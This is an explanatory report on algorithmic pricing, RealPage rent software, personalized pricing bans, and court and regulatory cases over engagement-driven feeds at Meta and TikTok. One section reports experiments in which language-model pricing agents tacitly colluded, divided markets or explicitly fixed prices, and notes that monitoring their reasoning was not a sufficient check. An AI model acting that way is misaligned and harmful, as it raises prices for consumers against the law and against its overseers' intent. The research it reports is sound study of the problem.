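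No public list shows which stations use the software, so the researchers inferred it from pricing behavior, as two of them, Clark and Ershov, explain in their 2023 summary, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. For each station, they found the week of the sharpest change in each of four measures: how often the station changed prices each day, how fast it responded to rivals, and how strongly its prices reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. If at least two of those weeks fell within four weeks of each other, they classed the station as an adopter. About 20% of stations qualified. Most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when vendors were promoting the software, which makes the classification more believable.

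Stations also choose whether to adopt the software, and those that expect higher margins anyway may be more likely to adopt it. The researchers therefore based their estimates on adoption by each station's brand, measured as the share of the brand's stations that had adopted. This works if a brand's decision affects a station's margin only through the software. A brand that changed its general pricing policy at the same time would distort the result.

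| Stations | Change in margin after adoption |
|---|---|
| All adopters | About +15% |
| Adopters with no local competitor | No increase |
| Markets of two or three stations where only some adopt | No increase |
| Markets of two or three stations where all adopt | Almost +40% |

These figures refer to the margin, not the price at the pump. If a station's margin were 10 cents a liter, a 40% increase would add 4 cents to the price.

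The second and third rows are the best evidence that the software weakened competition. The software raised margins only where stations had rivals, and in small markets only where every rival used it. A program that simply forecast demand better, or found drivers who would pay more, should have raised margins for stations without competitors too. In small markets where every rival used the software, stations also became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to follow an increase.

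That pattern resembles both the punishments in the simulations and ordinary price matching, and Brown and MacKay's model could explain it without learned collusion. Alternatively, neighboring stations may have bought the same product, and it may have coordinated them directly, as renters accused the software company RealPage of doing. Assad and colleagues could not see which product each station used. Clark and Ershov write that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behavior by any of the companies.

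The size of the effect is less certain than where it occurs. The team's 2020 working paper estimated an increase of 9% for stations with competitors and 28% in two-station markets where both stations adopted algorithmic pricing. The estimates grew as the method changed, but in both versions the increase appeared only where stations had competitors.

### Language models as price setters

Language models can set prices in a market without first being trained in it, so the main practical objection to Q-learning does not apply to them. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested such models in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. They chose GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models that reliably found the best price when it had no competitor.

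In every round, each seller's model received the unit cost, the results of the last 100 rounds and its own notes from the previous round. It then wrote new notes and set a price. Its top priority, according to the instructions, was to maximize the user's long-run profit. The instructions did not mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was also a computer program.

The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, both of which told the model to explore different pricing strategies. The first added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability." The second allowed risky experiments and included the statement that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold." The researchers ran 21 pairs of sellers with each version, for 300 rounds per pair.

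Both versions led to prices above the competitive level. With the first, profits came close to the monopoly level, and some pairs charged more than a monopolist would. With the second, the average price was $1.69 and the profit gain was about 55%. The information about lower prices does not explain this difference, because the models already had it with either version, and the wording changed how they used it. When the researchers asked whether undercutting a competitor usually sells more, models given either version answered yes all 20 times.

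Wording also affected how models bid in auctions. In simulated auctions between two models that valued an item equally, some were told that lower bids mean lower payments and others that higher bids win more often. The first group often bid well below the item's value and made an average profit of 11.5% of that value. The second group bid nearly the full value and averaged 0.6%. The difference is large, though each group had only 12 pairs.

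To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues searched the models' notes and found that models with the first version wrote more often about avoiding price wars. They then returned to earlier points in the simulations, replaced a model's notes with a sentence advising it to avoid a price war, and had it choose a price again. Prices rose by about 4 cents on average, and fell by about 4 cents when the sentence recommended undercutting instead. Both tests also erased some of the model's other notes, but this can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions. The text of the notes therefore influences the price, although 4 cents is a small part of the 45-cent gap between the two benchmarks.

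The evidence that these models punish price cuts is weaker than it is for Q-learning. With the first version, a seller whose rival had cut its price by 10 cents charged only about 1 cent less in the next round, other things equal. With the second, it charged about a fifth of a cent less. Reactions this small would hardly deter a rival that understood them. The models plausibly avoided price cuts mainly because they predicted a price war, whether or not the rival would have started one.

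When a seller with the more cautious first version of the instructions competed against one with the second, it charged more and earned less than its rival. Prices still stayed above the competitive level, so competition between sellers with differently worded instructions reduced the problem but did not remove it.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the first version's test with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. The average price was $1.79. The profit gain was about 43%, well below GPT-4's gain with the same instructions but still far above zero. In separate work, they found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in Anthropic's and Google's models.

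Language models can also avoid competition by dividing up a market. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which models chose how much of several products to sell. They came to specialize in different products, although they couldn't communicate directly. In some tests with AI shopkeepers, models that could message each other explicitly fixed prices.

Real markets have more products, more sellers and less predictable customers than these simulations, and Fish and colleagues stress that their market is simple. Companies have nevertheless begun to use pricing tools based on generative AI. The researchers list Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu among them.

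### Which remedies work?

A maximum price would have stopped the biology book's price rise within weeks, but it is hard to use against tacit collusion. In the simulated market, the monopoly price is only 31% above the competitive one, so a cap has to be set quite precisely to help. Fish and colleagues' instructions set a ceiling of 1.5 to 2.5 times the monopoly price, which was high enough that it should not have affected the result.

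In one test, telling a language model not to collude pushed prices below even the competitive level. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that a simple instruction to avoid tacit collusion, with no explanation of how, brought prices down to between $1.03 and $1.05, when a unit cost about $1. In the market described above, a price of $1.04 would leave each seller about $2 a round instead of $22, so a seller would have a strong reason to omit the instruction, especially if its competitors did too.

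A less direct instruction barely lowered prices. In theory, sellers that care less about future profit should collude less, and Calvano and colleagues' programs mostly fit this pattern. Fish and colleagues added to the second version of their instructions that profit now is always preferable to profit later. The average price fell only from $1.689 to $1.685, and price wars came up more often in the models' notes than before. The researchers speculate that any mention of the future, even one that plays down its importance, led the models to give it more weight.

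*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found that differences between the sellers' models generally weakened collusion, but a difference in size could strengthen it, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Requiring competitors to use different software would therefore not reliably prevent collusion.

Sellers might instead monitor what their models write. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) interprets the experiments with replaced notes as evidence that the models' reasoning has strategic content that can help explain their prices. But Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine models and concluded that reading this reasoning is not enough of a safeguard on its own. Asking a model directly is even less useful. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude, it said no.

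Governments can also slow down price changes, since fast reactions make it easier for sellers to punish a rival's price cut. Germany introduced such a rule for all gas stations on April 1, 2026, as part of a relief package for drivers rather than to target algorithms. Prices now peak once a day, at noon, instead of seven or eight times. ZEW's *The 12 O’Clock Fuel Regulation* (2026), a study by two German research institutes, found that gasoline margins rose by about six cents a liter in the first two weeks. Drivers had lost most of their daily chances to buy at a low point, and the study suggests that more predictable prices indirectly led to higher ones. Two weeks is a short period, and the war in Iran was disrupting oil prices at the time, but the result does not support the idea that less frequent price changes make fuel cheaper.

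Calvano and colleagues, like Clark and Ershov, propose that competition authorities test pricing programs in simulated markets, where a regulator can force a price cut and watch the response. Regulators could not test human managers this way. The tests would catch programs like those of 2020, but those programs coordinated far less after a change of partner, so a regulator would need to test each program against the rivals it actually faces. A seller using a language model can also change the outcome by editing one sentence of the model's instructions, so a test would show only how the model behaves with the wording the regulator tried.

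## Legal limits on rent software and personalized prices, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, US prosecutors and lawmakers have restricted software that sets rents using competing landlords' private records and software that sets an individual customer's price using data about that customer. Most of the new rules limit the information a seller's program may use but still allow the seller to maximize revenue.

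### How RealPage recommended rents

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to apartment landlords. The US Justice Department and several states sued it in August 2024 and added six large landlords as defendants in January 2025. Their complaint, reprinted in the Justice Department's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), is the fullest description of the software. It gives only the plaintiffs' side, but it quotes many of RealPage's documents.

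RealPage estimated that it had at least 80% of the market. Landlords with about 3 million apartments used its two main programs and sent RealPage new records every night, including the rent each tenant actually paid after discounts, the length of each lease, and the number of people who had visited or applied. RealPage also drew on its other products, which covered more than 16 million apartments, and phoned landlords more than 50,000 times a month. Most of this information was private, unlike advertised rents, which anyone can look up.

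A few times a year, RealPage used the pooled records to train models of supply and demand. Every night its newer program applied the models to each building and compared actual leasing with a target number of leases. It then estimated, partly from competitors' leases, how far the rent could rise without the building missing its target. The rent itself was open-ended. Landlords who used RealPage's advisers also agreed to judge the software by revenue growth rather than occupancy.

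Some of the program's rules favored higher rents. It calculated a range from competitors' rents and could recommend a rent above that range but never below it. Another feature, meant to keep too many leases from ending at the same time, could only raise rents. Even when a building's supply and demand were in balance, the program recommended an increase if competitors' rents had gone up. A renter's main protection against an increase is a cheaper apartment nearby, and that protection weakens when nearby buildings raise their rents together.

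RealPage made its recommendations easier to accept than to reject. A property manager could accept many at once but had to justify each rejection in writing. If a RealPage adviser disagreed, the dispute went to the manager's boss. An optional auto-accept feature approved changes within set limits, by default 3% a day and 8% a week, or $60 and $160 on a rent of $2,000. RealPage told its advisers to persuade reluctant landlords to switch the feature on with a limit of 0%, so that the advisers would only have to argue for a higher limit later.

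Landlords set 40% to 50% of new rents within 1% of the software's recommendation, and more than 85% within 5%. The 85% figure is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because it would also include rents that a manager kept at the previous day's level, ignoring a small recommended change.

The complaint also describes landlords coordinating without the software. In 2022, for example, a LivCor executive suggested to an executive at Camden, a competitor, that they raise some charges by 20%. The Camden executive replied, "I like your thinking." An open-ended revenue goal gave landlords a reason to want higher rents, but the alleged harm also required them to share information and expect their rivals to respond the same way.

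### The effect on rents

RealPage says its software helps renters. Its lawyer, Stephen Weissman, says the way the company uses data leads to "lower rents, less vacancies" and stronger competition, according to ProPublica.

Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) offer some support for this in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*. They studied rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019 and found that pricing software lowered rents in downturns and raised them in recoveries. They then tested whether landlords behaved as if they were maximizing their own profits or their combined profit. Combined profit fit the data better, but only among landlords using the same program. As with the German gas stations, this pattern is hard to explain by better forecasting alone.

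The size of the effect is uncertain. The paper estimates that coordination added an average of $25 a month to the rent of 4.2 million apartments, about $1.3 billion a year. In slides dated six days later, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) put the increase at $53 a month and warn that the results are "not forensic evidence of collusion or price fixing". The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) reported that RealPage's algorithms priced nearly one in four apartments in larger buildings. The White House economists estimated a cost of $70 a month, or 4% of rent, but they assumed that landlords were coordinating, so their figure does not independently confirm coordination.

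Skeptics argue that the effect might be small when buildings are nearly full. If one landlord raises the rent, a nearly full building next door has few apartments for the renters who leave. According to an analysis published by PYMNTS, the landlord would therefore lose few renters to that building even without coordinating, and has less to gain from coordinating with it. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) point out in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* that shared information can also change prices without collusion. A landlord who learns that demand is strong everywhere may raise the rent while competing as hard as before.

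### The November 2025 settlement

RealPage settled with the Justice Department on November 24, 2025. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains the terms, which set different rules for calculating rents and for training the models used to calculate them.

| Information | Limit |
|---|---|
| The landlord's own records and public data, when recommending a rent | Allowed |
| Competitors' private data, when recommending a rent | Banned, with narrow exceptions |
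| Private data, when training a model | At least 12 months old and not from a current lease |
| Location, when training the three existing models | No narrower than a state |
| Location, when training new models on private data | No narrower than the whole country |

Lease data more than 16 months old count as expired, because only about 7% of leases run longer than a year. RealPage is also not allowed to train its models on private rents, except for one model that predicts whether a tenant will accept a renewal offer. The age limit keeps the models from learning competitors' current rents, and the location limit keeps them from learning the conditions in individual cities.

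One exception helps new buildings. If a landlord has less than two years of records for a building and none for a comparable one, RealPage may use records from another owner's building, but only if that building is in a different metropolitan area.

The settlement also changes the software. If the program can recommend rents up to 5% above the top of the market range, it must also be able to recommend rents up to 5% below the bottom. For a range of $1,400 to $1,800, the limits would be $1,330 and $1,890. The landlord must choose the percentage, and RealPage may not reward landlords for accepting recommendations. An outside monitor will check compliance for at least three years, and the government can inspect the code. The settlement lasts seven years, though the government may end it after four.

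The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a non-profit group that favors strong competition enforcement, argued that these limits may not be enough because landlords would still get recommendations from the same set of pricing rules. For example, RealPage could recommend a 20% increase to all its customers in a city without using any private data. Each landlord could then safely adopt half of the increase, knowing that competitors had probably received similar advice. The institute also noted that a landlord could still collect competitors' private figures and enter them to get its own recommendations, and that RealPage could train its models on recent local data from public sources such as the property website Zillow.

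The institute also warned that models trained on old, statewide data may be slow to detect falling demand in one city, so the limits could reduce the benefit renters had received in downturns. After considering eight public comments, the Justice Department stood by the settlement, and a federal judge approved it in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The settlement did not require RealPage to admit wrongdoing, according to WSOC-TV, a Charlotte television station. The law firm Taft told landlords they could carry on "mostly with business as usual."

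Other settlements have cost more. In October 2026, a court in Tennessee approved nearly $360 million for renters who had sued RealPage and about 50 landlords, according to Strupp (2026), *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. Greystar, one of the country's largest landlords, agreed to pay nine states $7 million and to stop using such software, Courthouse News reported. RealPage has argued that its federal settlement also resolves the states' claims, but the states disagree, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. Because these defendants settled, the courts did not decide in their cases whether the software broke the law.

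Some governments have restricted the software more directly. New York's ban on using algorithms to set rents took effect on December 15, 2025, and RealPage sued to overturn it, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Algorithmic Rent Pricing Ban Goes Into Effect Under New Law* (2025). California also passed a ban. Seattle's rule, approved in June 2025, fines landlords $7,500 each time they use an algorithmic service to help set a rent, according to Shelterforce's *Legislators Push Back Against Rent Setting Software* (2025). Morgan Lewis' *Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Litigation Expands Under New State and Local Laws* (2026) describes a new set of lawsuits under such rules. These suits may be easier to win than antitrust cases.

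Opponents point out that rents have kept rising where these bans apply. Asking rents rose 7.3% in a year in New York City and 16.9% in San Francisco, according to the Washington Examiner's *The tech ban driving up housing prices* (2026). Both cities have severe housing shortages, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the bans, but they suggest that any savings were too small to offset the other causes of rising rents.

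### Amazon's Project Nessie

A seller can raise prices above the competitive level without its rivals' private data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer law, accuses Amazon of doing this with a program code-named Project Nessie. The FTC says the program predicted on which products other online stores would follow an Amazon price increase, and that it cost US households more than $1 billion, according to Marianas Variety's *US judge sets October 2026 trial for FTC antitrust suit against Amazon*.

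Suppose Amazon and a competitor both sell a toaster for $20. If the competitor's software matches Amazon's price, Amazon can raise its price to $22 and lose few customers, because the toaster soon costs $22 at both stores. If the competitor stays at $20, Amazon can lower its price again. To do this, Amazon needs only public prices and a good prediction of how its competitor will react.

Amazon has said that Nessie was meant to stop its price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low, that it didn't work as intended, and that the company scrapped it years ago. Amazon also says the FTC has mistaken "common retail practices" for illegal conduct. Price matching can push prices unsustainably low, but a minimum price would be enough to prevent that, and the FTC's accusation concerns price increases that competitors followed.

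In 2024, a judge allowed the FTC's claims against Amazon to proceed (Fortune, 2024). At that stage, the judge had to assume the FTC's allegations were true. New Jersey and Pennsylvania later lost their state-law claims over the program, according to Law360. The FTC's trial is due to start on March 29, 2027, according to MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027*.

### Predicting what one customer will pay

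Personalized pricing depends on information about the buyer. A seller records the prices it has offered, who bought, and what it knew about each person, such as location, device, past purchases or data from a broker. It can then fit a model that estimates each new customer's chance of buying at each price. To maximize revenue, the program picks the price for which

price × chance of buying

is highest. In this invented example, it must choose between $10 and $12.

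| Customer | Chance of buying at $10 | Chance at $12 | Expected revenue at $10 | Expected revenue at $12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 40% | $6.00 | $4.80 |
| Second | 80% | 75% | $8.00 | $9.00 |
| Average | 70% | 57.5% | $7.00 | $6.90 |

With personal data, the program charges the first customer $10 and the second $12. Without data that distinguishes them, it uses averages and charges both $10. Removing the data saves the second customer $2 without changing the program's goal.

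Personalized pricing can also lower prices. Suppose that at a price of p dollars, 100 − p people in a richer group will buy, and 100 − 2p people in a poorer group will, so nobody in the poorer group will pay more than $50. The single price that brings in the most revenue is $33.33. With a separate price for each group, the richer group pays $50 and the poorer one $25. The second row of the table shows the result if 100 − 5p people in the poorer group will buy, so nobody in it will pay more than $20.

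| Most the poorer group will pay | Best single price | Best separate prices | Change in revenue | Change in consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $33.33 | $50 and $25 | +$417 | −$625 |
| $20 | $50 | $50 and $10 | +$500 | +$250 |

In the first case, the poorer group gains, but customers as a whole lose more than the seller gains. In the second, a single price would be too high for the poorer group, so separate prices help them and cost the richer group nothing. The customers' gain depends on the seller making fairly crude predictions, because a seller that knew exactly what each person would pay could charge that amount and leave customers no surplus.

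The best-known evidence of different prices for the same groceries comes from Instacart, a US delivery service. In December 2025, Consumer Reports and the Groundwork Collaborative, an advocacy group, reported that 437 volunteers had checked prices for the same items from the same stores at the same time. About three-quarters of the items had more than one price, and the highest was up to 23% above the lowest. Instacart said the differences came from random tests and did not depend on personal data, and it ended the tests later that month. The study is good evidence that shoppers unknowingly paid different prices, but it does not show that Instacart charged people according to what they could afford. Random tests do produce the data a seller would need to learn how different customers respond to price, though.

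It is unclear how common personalized pricing is. Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026) quotes the retail analyst Neil Saunders, who thinks it is not yet widespread among mainstream retailers but is growing. In October 2026, the FTC ordered nine companies, including Uber, Walmart and Target, to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay (Smalley, *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, 2026). New York City's council has cited a whistleblower who said a ride-hailing app charged people more when their phone batteries were low. This is one person's account of an unnamed company, so it is better evidence of what such a program could do than of what companies usually do.

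### From disclosure to bans

New York State began with a law requiring disclosure. Since November 2025, most sellers that use a customer's personal data to set a price have had to display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The notice doesn't show whether the price is higher or lower than anyone else's.

Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey have since passed bans, and Seattle's mayor signed one in October 2026. The bans vary in scope. New Jersey's applies to groceries and lets customers sue.

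On November 12, 2026, New York City's council voted 44 to 5 to ban surveillance pricing, the critics' name for personalized pricing. According to EPIC's *New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing*, the bill covers any algorithm that uses personal data to offer customers different prices for the same thing. Smalley reports that the bill sets fines of up to $1,000 per violation and exempts genuine, transparent discounts, including loyalty programs and reductions for students and veterans. Mayor Zohran Mamdani praised the vote but had not signed the bill as of November 17. A similar state bill passed in June and was still waiting for Governor Kathy Hochul's signature in mid-November. Its supporters feared she would weaken it before signing.

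The exceptions preserve some of the lower prices in the examples above, but they also let stores get around the ban. A store could raise its list price from $10 to $12 and give a $2 loyalty coupon to customers who would otherwise leave. This has the same result as charging two prices, so the ban's effect depends largely on how strictly the city decides which discounts are genuine.

### Restricting what the program may know

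The main advantage of limiting a pricing program's inputs, rather than capping the price itself, is that no official has to decide what rent or price is fair. A landlord without competitors' private data can still raise the rent when demand is high and cut it when apartments stand empty, whereas a fixed maximum can cause shortages, as Nevada's emergency cap on ride fares did. Inspectors can also check which data a program uses more easily than they can judge whether a rent is competitive.

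The main weakness of restricting data is that a program can still pursue the same goal with whatever information remains. A seller barred from using someone's income could infer much the same from a postal code, so the New York City bill's broad ban on personal data is safer than a list of forbidden facts. For rents, public data may be enough to keep prices high. In the pricing simulations, programs learned to do this using only past prices and their own profits, and Project Nessie allegedly did something similar by predicting how rivals would react. Removing past prices made the simulated programs compete, but the RealPage settlement leaves public prices available.

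Limits on input data are therefore more likely to work against personalized prices than against high rents. A program that has no data about individual customers can't tailor prices to them, and investigators can test for tailored prices by having several people request a price for the same item at the same time. But rents can remain too high even if RealPage obeys every limit on its data. The American Antitrust Institute asked the Justice Department to keep tracking rents in the affected cities and reopen the case if rents stay above the competitive level.

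## Courts and regulators on engagement-driven feeds, 2026

In March 2026, two American juries ruled against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in cases about young users, and one of them also ruled against YouTube. In August, a New Mexico judge limited teenagers in the state to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram but refused to order any change to the algorithms that rank their feeds. The European Commission, which enforces the EU's rules for large platforms, however, says TikTok needs to change its recommender.

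### Paying people to cut down

Long hours on an app don't prove compulsion, since people may be glad to have spent them. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) looked for evidence that people use their phones more than they want to. They tracked the phone use of about 2,000 American adults and offered a random group $50 for every hour by which they cut their average daily use of social media, YouTube and web browsers over 20 days. The group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. It still used these apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Heavy use therefore seems to be partly habit, with earlier use leading to more use later.

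Another random group received software to set its own daily limits, which took effect the next day. This group cut its use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. That suggests some of them had trouble controlling their use, since people with perfect self-control would have no use for the software. The economists estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. That figure depends on their model of how people form habits, so it is less certain than the measured reductions.

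People may also stay on an app because everyone else is there. Bursztyn and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would need to deactivate an account for four weeks. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram if other students kept their accounts. But the students would on average have paid $28 to have everyone, themselves included, deactivate TikTok, and $10 for Instagram. By that second measure, the average user would be better off if TikTok didn't exist, even though they would need $59 to give it up alone for four weeks.

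If many users are in such a trap, a limit on everyone might free them, but a tool that helps one person quit will not. The trap doesn't depend on engagement ranking, because a popular app with a chronological feed could also trap people who fear missing out.

### Screen-time tools that companies already offered

Platforms had their own time limits before the trials, but these were much easier to ignore. In 2023, TikTok gave users under 18 a default limit of 60 minutes a day, which they could exceed by entering a code. According to internal documents from a lawsuit by Kentucky, which NPR reported in 2024, average use in TikTok's test fell from about 108.5 to 107 minutes a day. The drop was 1.4%, compared with 16% in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues.

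The two groups differed in age. The adults had also volunteered for a study and chosen their own limits, and some of them had to wait before overriding a limit or could not override it at all. Instagram's Teen Accounts, introduced in 2024, mute notifications overnight and remind users to leave after an hour. Those reminders are easy to dismiss, as are YouTube's break reminders. A company that earns more when people stay longer has little commercial reason to make such a tool stricter.

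### Do the feeds harm teenagers?

The economists studied only adults and college students, and researchers disagree about how much social media harms teenagers. Both views were presented at the New Mexico trial. The state's expert Zachary Ward estimated that 26% of young people in New Mexico with symptoms of depression would not have had them without social media. The figure was 20% for anxiety and 40% for disordered eating among middle school pupils.

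Epidemiologists call such a number an attributable fraction. In its simplest form, if a share e of young people use social media and users are R times as likely as non-users to have symptoms, the fraction is

e(R − 1) / [1 + e(R − 1)]

If 95% of teenagers use social media, a fraction of 26% corresponds to an R of about 1.37, meaning that users are about 37% more likely than non-users to have symptoms. The formula assumes that social media causes the whole difference. If half of the difference arose because depressed teenagers spend more time online, R would be about 1.19 and the fraction would fall to 15%.

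Meta's experts testified that studies do not definitively establish that social media causes mental illness. In the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), Judge Bryan Biedscheid rejected their approach as too restrictive. He weighed the evidence as a whole, including testimony from doctors who treat local children, and concluded that Meta's platforms were a substantial cause of a mental health crisis among the state's youth. A civil court needs to find only that a claim is more likely true than not, so he could reasonably reach that conclusion on evidence that would not settle the matter for scientists.

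A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2023 that the research did not show social media changing adolescents' health across the whole population. Some of the best causal evidence, however, suggests that it can do harm. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times and found that students' mental health worsened after it arrived. The effect was about a fifth the size of that of losing a job. But the study covered college students, and Facebook reached most colleges before it introduced its News Feed in 2006, so engagement ranking can't have been the original cause.

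Heavy use probably harms some teenagers, especially when it makes them sleep less. The average effect is uncertain, and how much of it is due to ranking is even less certain.

### The Los Angeles verdict

The plaintiff in Los Angeles was a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to YouTube and Instagram as a child. TikTok and the owner of Snapchat settled before the trial. In March, the jury found Meta and YouTube liable and awarded her $6 million. The trial judge upheld the verdict in June.

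Her lawyers attacked the design of the apps rather than any particular post. This mattered because Section 230, a US law from 1996, generally protects websites from liability for what their users publish. The award is tiny for Meta, whose advertising revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $59.36 billion, or about $6 million every 13 minutes. It matters because thousands of similar claims are still waiting for trial. The verdict is limited evidence about feeds in general, because the jury had to decide only what had happened to one person.

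### New Mexico's 90 hours

New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta in 2023. In March 2026, a jury found that the company had committed 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law by misleading young people about the risks of its apps. The penalty was $375 million, based on the maximum of $5,000 per violation.

Biedscheid then held a second trial, without a jury, on whether the platforms were a public nuisance, a legal category for activities that harm a whole community. On August 6, he ruled that they were. Lubin (2026), who was an expert witness in the case, writes in *Why New Mexico v. Meta Matters* that no social media platform had lost a public nuisance case before.

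The ruling requires Meta to put $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment, according to PPC Land (2026), a news site for the advertising industry. The state had proposed 15 years of funding. Biedscheid allowed five and reduced the amount further because other companies' apps had contributed to the harm.

He based much of the ruling on Meta's own documents. A presentation from May 2020 used arrows to link fewer notifications to fewer sessions and less time spent. Another, from August 2022, reported signs of problematic use among 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week, and late-night use that probably displaced sleep among 7.4%. The documents are good evidence that Meta knew its pursuit of engagement had harmful effects, though the 18.3% figure doesn't measure how many of those teenagers would have had problems with a different feed.

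For the next five years, Meta must turn off most notifications to minors in New Mexico overnight and during school hours, and hide the number of likes unless a parent agrees to show it. It must also stop minors from using Facebook and Instagram for more than 90 hours a month in total, an average of three hours a day in a 30-day month.

Because the 90-hour limit is monthly, a teenager could spend six hours a day on the apps for 15 days and then lose access for the other 15, or spend six hours on each of eight weekend days and just under two hours on each of the other 22 days. The limit would matter to the heaviest users, but most teenagers would never notice it. According to PPC Land's account of Meta's data, 1% of New Mexico's teenagers on Facebook spend at least 290 minutes a day there. That is at least 145 hours in a 30-day month on Facebook alone, so they would have to cut back by more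 than a third.

A cap like this doesn't change the ranking formula, but it limits what the company can gain from it. Once a teenager is sure to reach 90 hours, a more compelling video brings Meta no extra time, much as if its goal had become min(hours, 90). The cap doesn't reduce Meta's incentive to seek more time from a teenager who spends 30 hours a month on the apps.

According to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, the limit covers only New Mexico's children. It has no deadline and Meta is appealing, so it may not apply for some time. If Meta posts a bond, the five years will pause until the appeal ends.

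### Why the judge left the ranking alone

Biedscheid agreed with the state that algorithmic recommendations can trap young users in harmful loops, and that autoplay and infinite scroll (a feed that never ends) make an app hard to stop using. He still refused to restrict any of them.

He called the state's proposals for the algorithms "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". A court enforces an order by checking whether the company has complied, and it can check a figure such as 90 hours much more easily than an instruction to put well-being first.

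He also thought an order on ranking would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230, because it would change how Meta displays other people's posts. He had already held that Section 230 did not block the state's claim, since the claim concerned design. So in his view, a state can hold a company liable for a harmful design even where a court cannot order the company to change it.

Restricting autoplay and infinite scroll also raised a problem of fairness. Meta's competitors use both features but were not part of the case, and Biedscheid feared that restricting Meta alone could threaten its business. He left industry-wide rules to lawmakers and government agencies. His concern about competition is reasonable, because teenagers who find Instagram less absorbing can open TikTok, and the restrictions would then hurt Meta without helping them. But the same concern applies to the 90-hour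 limit, which he imposed anyway.

Meta's lawyers had compared the company to a polluting factory, which a court may order to stop polluting but may not close. Biedscheid adopted the comparison, treating harm to children as the pollution, and wrote that granting the state's requests on algorithms would amount to putting the factory in receivership. The comparison arguably supports the state too, since factories often reduce pollution by changing how they make things.

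In practice, he did restrict one recommender, Meta's system for suggesting accounts to follow. In a 2019 test, 26% of the accounts it suggested to suspected groomers belonged to teenagers. The order forbids Meta to recommend any minor's account to an adult who is not already connected to it. This does not change the software's goal, and anyone with a test account can check whether Meta complies. The state might have had more success with its other requests about the algorithms if they had been as specific.

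### Meta's settlement with the states

Later that month, Meta accepted a stricter time limit in a separate federal case. On August 26, it settled with the attorneys general of 47 states without admitting wrongdoing (Jackson, 2026, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*). Meta will pay up to about $17 billion over ten years. It has six months to start cutting teenagers off after two hours a day and locking them out overnight (PPC Land, 2026, *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*). The daily limit comes to 60 hours in a 30-day month, a third less than New Mexico's limit, and teenagers can't save up hours for the weekend. Meta says direct messages are exempt so that teenagers can stay in touch with family and friends.

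Meta owes about 30% of the settlement, or $5.3 billion, only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar protections, including a limit of one hour a day, and together pay the same amount, according to PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. This gives the states a strong reason to press both companies. If they succeeded, Meta would pay more but would no longer compete for teenagers against apps without limits.

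Security Affairs' *Meta to Pay Up to $18B Over Teen Social Media Use* points out that Meta can still maximize engagement during the two hours. The company must provide a chronological home feed only if a user asks for one. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University told Jackson that this was a missed opportunity, because few people change their default settings and many dislike chronological feeds. She would have preferred a feed that people could shape by choosing subjects and accounts. The 2020 trial on Facebook gives her doubts some support, because its chronological feed carried more material from untrustworthy sources.

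### The Commission's case against TikTok

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. On February 6, 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had done neither for the risk of compulsive use. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok disregarded warning signs such as how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. The Commission also preliminarily found that TikTok's time limits are too easy to dismiss, which is consistent with the company's own test of its 60-minute limit.

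The Commission suggested that TikTok disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, and adapt its recommender. It did not specify what the recommender should maximize instead. That request is about as vague as New Mexico's, but the Act makes it easier to enforce, because the company, rather than the regulator, has to find a remedy and show that it works.

TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them, according to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The largest possible fine is 6% of the worldwide revenue of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. The maximum would be about $11 billion if ByteDance reached the $186 billion in revenue it reportedly hoped for in 2025.

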